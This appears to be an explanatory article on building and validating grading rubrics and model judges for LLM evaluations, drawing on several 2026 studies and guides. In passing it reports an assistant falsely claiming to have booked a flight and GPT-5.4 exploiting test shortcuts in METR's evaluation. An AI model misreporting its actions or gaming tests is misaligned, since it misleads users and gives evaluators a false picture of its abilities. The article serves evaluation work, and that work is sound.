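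A list of named diets solves most of this problem, since any competent judge can tell whether an answer recommends the paleo diet. The list doesn't cover diets the dietitian didn't think of, so the team should also keep the broad criterion and have a dietitian apply it to a sample of answers.

The two allergen checks differ mainly in how much harm a mistake can do. A user who asked about allergens will notice if the answer doesn't mention them and can ask again, but probably won't notice if it lists wheat and leaves out milk.

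The school-year check is misleading in a different way. A judge would have to know what students have usually covered by that year and which steps they find hard, though the requirement seems clear because the prompt gives the year.

### When to use code

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends using code wherever possible, using a model where code won't do or the team needs more flexibility, and having people validate the results. Code is fast, cheap and easy to debug, and it gives the same result every time. The flight check is based on an example in the guide. An assistant may tell the user that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, and a judge that reads only the conversation could easily mark the booking as successful.

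Code can reject good outputs that take an unexpected form. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether models can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. One of several faults was that the grader required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%. Code that compares numbers should therefore allow a margin.

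Code is also a poor choice for the list of diets. A program that searches for "ketogenic" would fail an answer that tells the user to avoid the ketogenic diet. One of OpenAI's text-matching checks is also case-sensitive, so a search for "milk" would miss "Milk".

Anthropic suggests letting a model judge return "Unknown" when it lacks enough information, and using a separate judge for each quality. Allowing "Unknown" is particularly useful for checks that the output alone can't settle, because a person can then review the unknown cases instead of relying on a guess.

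A team that prefers easy checks may also measure the wrong thing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that automation leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score. For example, a breakfast rubric might have twelve checks on format and only one on sugar.

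### How reliably judges apply a given criterion

Leaving a check to a judge makes sense only if judges can apply clear criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the work of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks in many steps. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs of an output and a human-written criterion. Of these, 1,615 involve research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 involve logs of coding work averaging 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers then resolved the disagreements.

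The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two figures: the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. This matters because the agents met 698 of the 843 coding criteria. A judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The table shows six of the 18 judges:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs | Coding logs, tool use only |
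| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| People, average of the two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 | |

The researchers stress the noise that remains, but the best model judges did about as well as people. The comparison slightly favors the people, because their labels became the reference wherever the two groups of people agreed. If both groups made the same mistake, it was scored as correct, and a judge that gave the right answer was marked wrong.

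A judge that scores near 90 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a judge of the coding logs passes 89.4% of the met criteria and fails 89.4% of the unmet ones. It would correctly report about 130 of the 145 failures, but would also fail about 74 of the 698 met criteria. More than a third of the failures it reports would be wrong, so a person should check each reported failure before anyone acts on it.

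Small models may be good enough for some of this work. Qwen3.5-9B was within 7 points of the best judge on research reports but almost 18 points behind on coding logs. Some judges were particularly weak on tool use, but the log often records it, so code can directly check criteria such as whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit.

Peng and colleagues describe two common mistakes, in which the judge either accepts partial evidence as a full pass or adds a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain. In one case, an assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or keys, and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. The criterion prohibited quoting or paraphrasing the hidden instructions, but the judge passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret.

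Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs. This is more encouraging than Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that their language models nearly always repeated a decision model's confident errors. But the two results measure different things, and Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous criteria, which judges may all misread in the same way. A second judge is probably more useful when the criterion is clear.

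The researchers also tried several ways of running the judges, using six models and a fifth of the data:

- Putting four or five criteria in one request lowered every model's score on coding logs, often by 10 points or more. It made little difference on research reports.
- Taking a majority vote of three to five verdicts from the same judge gave most of the benefit that voting could give.
- Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

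The coding part of this smaller set probably contains only about 29 unmet criteria, so the verdict on any one of them can change the score by about 2 points. The drop from combining criteria is large enough to take seriously, but differences of a few points between prompts are too small.

These results apply mainly to checks that are already close to routine. The researchers removed criteria that depended on subjective preferences or missing outside information, such as a requirement to use "the most up-to-date" information with no date given. People also wrote all the criteria, so RuVerBench doesn't measure how well models write criteria, only how well they apply them.

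### The staged workflow

Szymanski and colleagues propose a workflow that gives experts, lay users and models different jobs at different times. Its five guidelines are listed here roughly in the order a team would use them.

Before anyone sees outputs:

1. Experts write criteria from the task alone.
2. Models write basic criteria that check whether an output covers everything in the prompt.
3. Models help people turn vague criteria into ones that a judge can apply.

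After outputs are available:

4. Experts return, if time allows, to look for errors and omissions.
5. Lay users contribute criteria on clarity and format during usability testing, which the team would probably run anyway.

For the breakfast question, a dietitian would first set the limit on sugar. A model would then check the list against the prompt and flag that nothing covers allergens. This check could have helped the expert in the study who at first overlooked allergens. The model might also prompt the dietitian to define "a healthier cereal".

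When the experts return, Szymanski and colleagues want them to mark errors, missing information and flawed reasoning instead of giving quick scores. Using the design researcher Don Norman's distinction between reacting and reflecting, they suspect that people who react quickly are more likely to let the outputs change their standards. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare quick reactions with reflection. A team will also need some pass/fail grades, because it can't measure a judge's error rate with comments.

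The whole workflow is still untested. Some of its parts have support from other research, and others look too strict.

The most doubtful advice is to keep outputs away from models when they write criteria. Shen and colleagues' judges did better with rubrics written using sample outputs, and the models in the 2024 study weren't told to look for faults. A reasonable compromise is to have the model write its first list from the task, then let it propose additions from outputs if the team tests those additions on new outputs.

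An expert also needs to approve clearer wording, because a model can change what a criterion means while clarifying it. Research cited in *Agreement Without Alignment* found that model judges tend to agree more with people when they are given representative examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion, and less when rubrics are more complex. Some criteria should also stay vague. Szymanski and colleagues noticed that participants occasionally left a criterion broad on purpose, to mark a point that people would need to discuss.

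Evaluators already use parts of this arrangement. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has experts write the grading guidance for long scientific tasks and then scores the answers automatically. At Descript, a video-editing company described in Anthropic's guide, the product team defines the criteria, a model applies them, and people periodically check the results. OpenAI advises businesses to have a domain expert regularly audit the grading model and also read the system's logs.

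The International Network is more willing than Szymanski and colleagues to accept that evaluators may need to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, as long as they record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

### When there is no expert

Szymanski and colleagues think having a model write criteria from the prompt would be particularly useful when a team can't involve experts, but they say models shouldn't work alone on high-stakes evaluations. Within those limits, a model can run the routine checks and compare an output with a document the team trusts, such as a food label. It can also flag answers that mention medication or a named diet, so the team can hold them back until an expert has read them.

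Hiring non-experts to grade instead may not help much. RAND, an American research organization, found that its best automatic grader using a single rubric matched and sometimes outperformed a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Lay users are more useful for saying whether they understand the answer.

The team should also narrow what it claims. When Shah and colleagues had a model write rubrics for medical notes, they asked only whether a note accurately captured what was said during the visit. That is much closer to a routine check than judging whether the doctor made good decisions.

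Routine checks can support the claim that the breakfast chatbot's answers address users' questions in the requested form, but not that its advice is safe. An answer that recommends carb cycling could meet all twelve routine criteria, and a reader who saw only "100%" could wrongly conclude that the advice was safe. The team should call the figure a score on routine checks and list diet safety as not assessed.

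### Substitutes for an expert

Published guidelines are the most obvious substitute for an expert. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), several models together find authoritative medical evidence and write criteria from it. On two medical benchmarks, these criteria covered more of the reference key points than generic criteria or criteria that a model wrote directly. They also better separated good answers from slightly flawed ones.

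The dietitian's sugar limit could have come from a guideline, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's advice to treat 20% of the daily value or more as high. But someone still has to choose the right guideline for the user. For example, advice to eat more fibre suits the breakfast question but may be wrong for someone having a flare-up of Crohn's disease.

Another option is to use answers that experts have already written. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a model turns physicians' advice on real cases into criteria with weights from −10 to 10. These criteria keep the details of the case, which a general guideline can't do. But the model may treat one physician's choices as the only correct ones. The Rubricon researchers dropped one of their methods because of the same problem.

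If experts have written rubrics for similar questions, a team can show these to the model as examples, as Dhole did. This worked better than training the model. The rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics was 0.545 with retrieved examples, 0.457 after training to imitate physicians' rubrics, and 0.331 after reinforcement learning. Retrieval also raised the share of overlapping pairs of criteria from 12.6% to 17.0%, so somebody should merge duplicates before adding up the weights. It also requires a suitable collection of rubrics, which a team in a new field may not have.

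An expert may be available for only a few hours. The dietitians and teachers spent about ten minutes per prompt on their first criteria, so three hours would cover about 18 prompts. At the 17.7 minutes per rubric that clinicians needed in the Hyperscribe study, three hours would cover about ten rubrics.

No study seems to compare these options directly. A few hours with an expert is probably best, because an expert can notice that a sensible-looking criterion is wrong for a particular user. If the product handles more questions than the expert can cover, the expert should first write the limits and exclusions that apply to many questions, such as the list of diets, then read the model's criteria and grade a sample of outputs in the time left. Guidelines and retrieved rubrics can cover some of what the expert doesn't get to.

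### What to disclose

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, how closely the test reflects that claim, and how they checked that the result is valid. The playbook is about tests of the most capable models, but the same three points apply to tests of everyday products, such as a chatbot that recommends cereal.

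The checks can change a result a lot. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

If no expert took part, the team should also disclose who or what wrote the criteria, whether the author had seen outputs, whether the author or judge is related to the model under test, and which areas nobody assessed. The International Network recommends validating any judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, so the team should report the size of that sample and the level of agreement. Non-experts can provide those verdicts for routine checks, but their agreement with a judge on diet safety would be weak evidence that the judge is right.

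For the breakfast chatbot, a team could write: "A language model wrote the 14 criteria from the users' questions, without seeing any answers. A model from another developer applied them. Two staff members, neither a dietitian, checked 60 of its verdicts and agreed with 55. The score measures whether answers cover what users asked for. We did not assess whether the dietary advice is accurate or safe."
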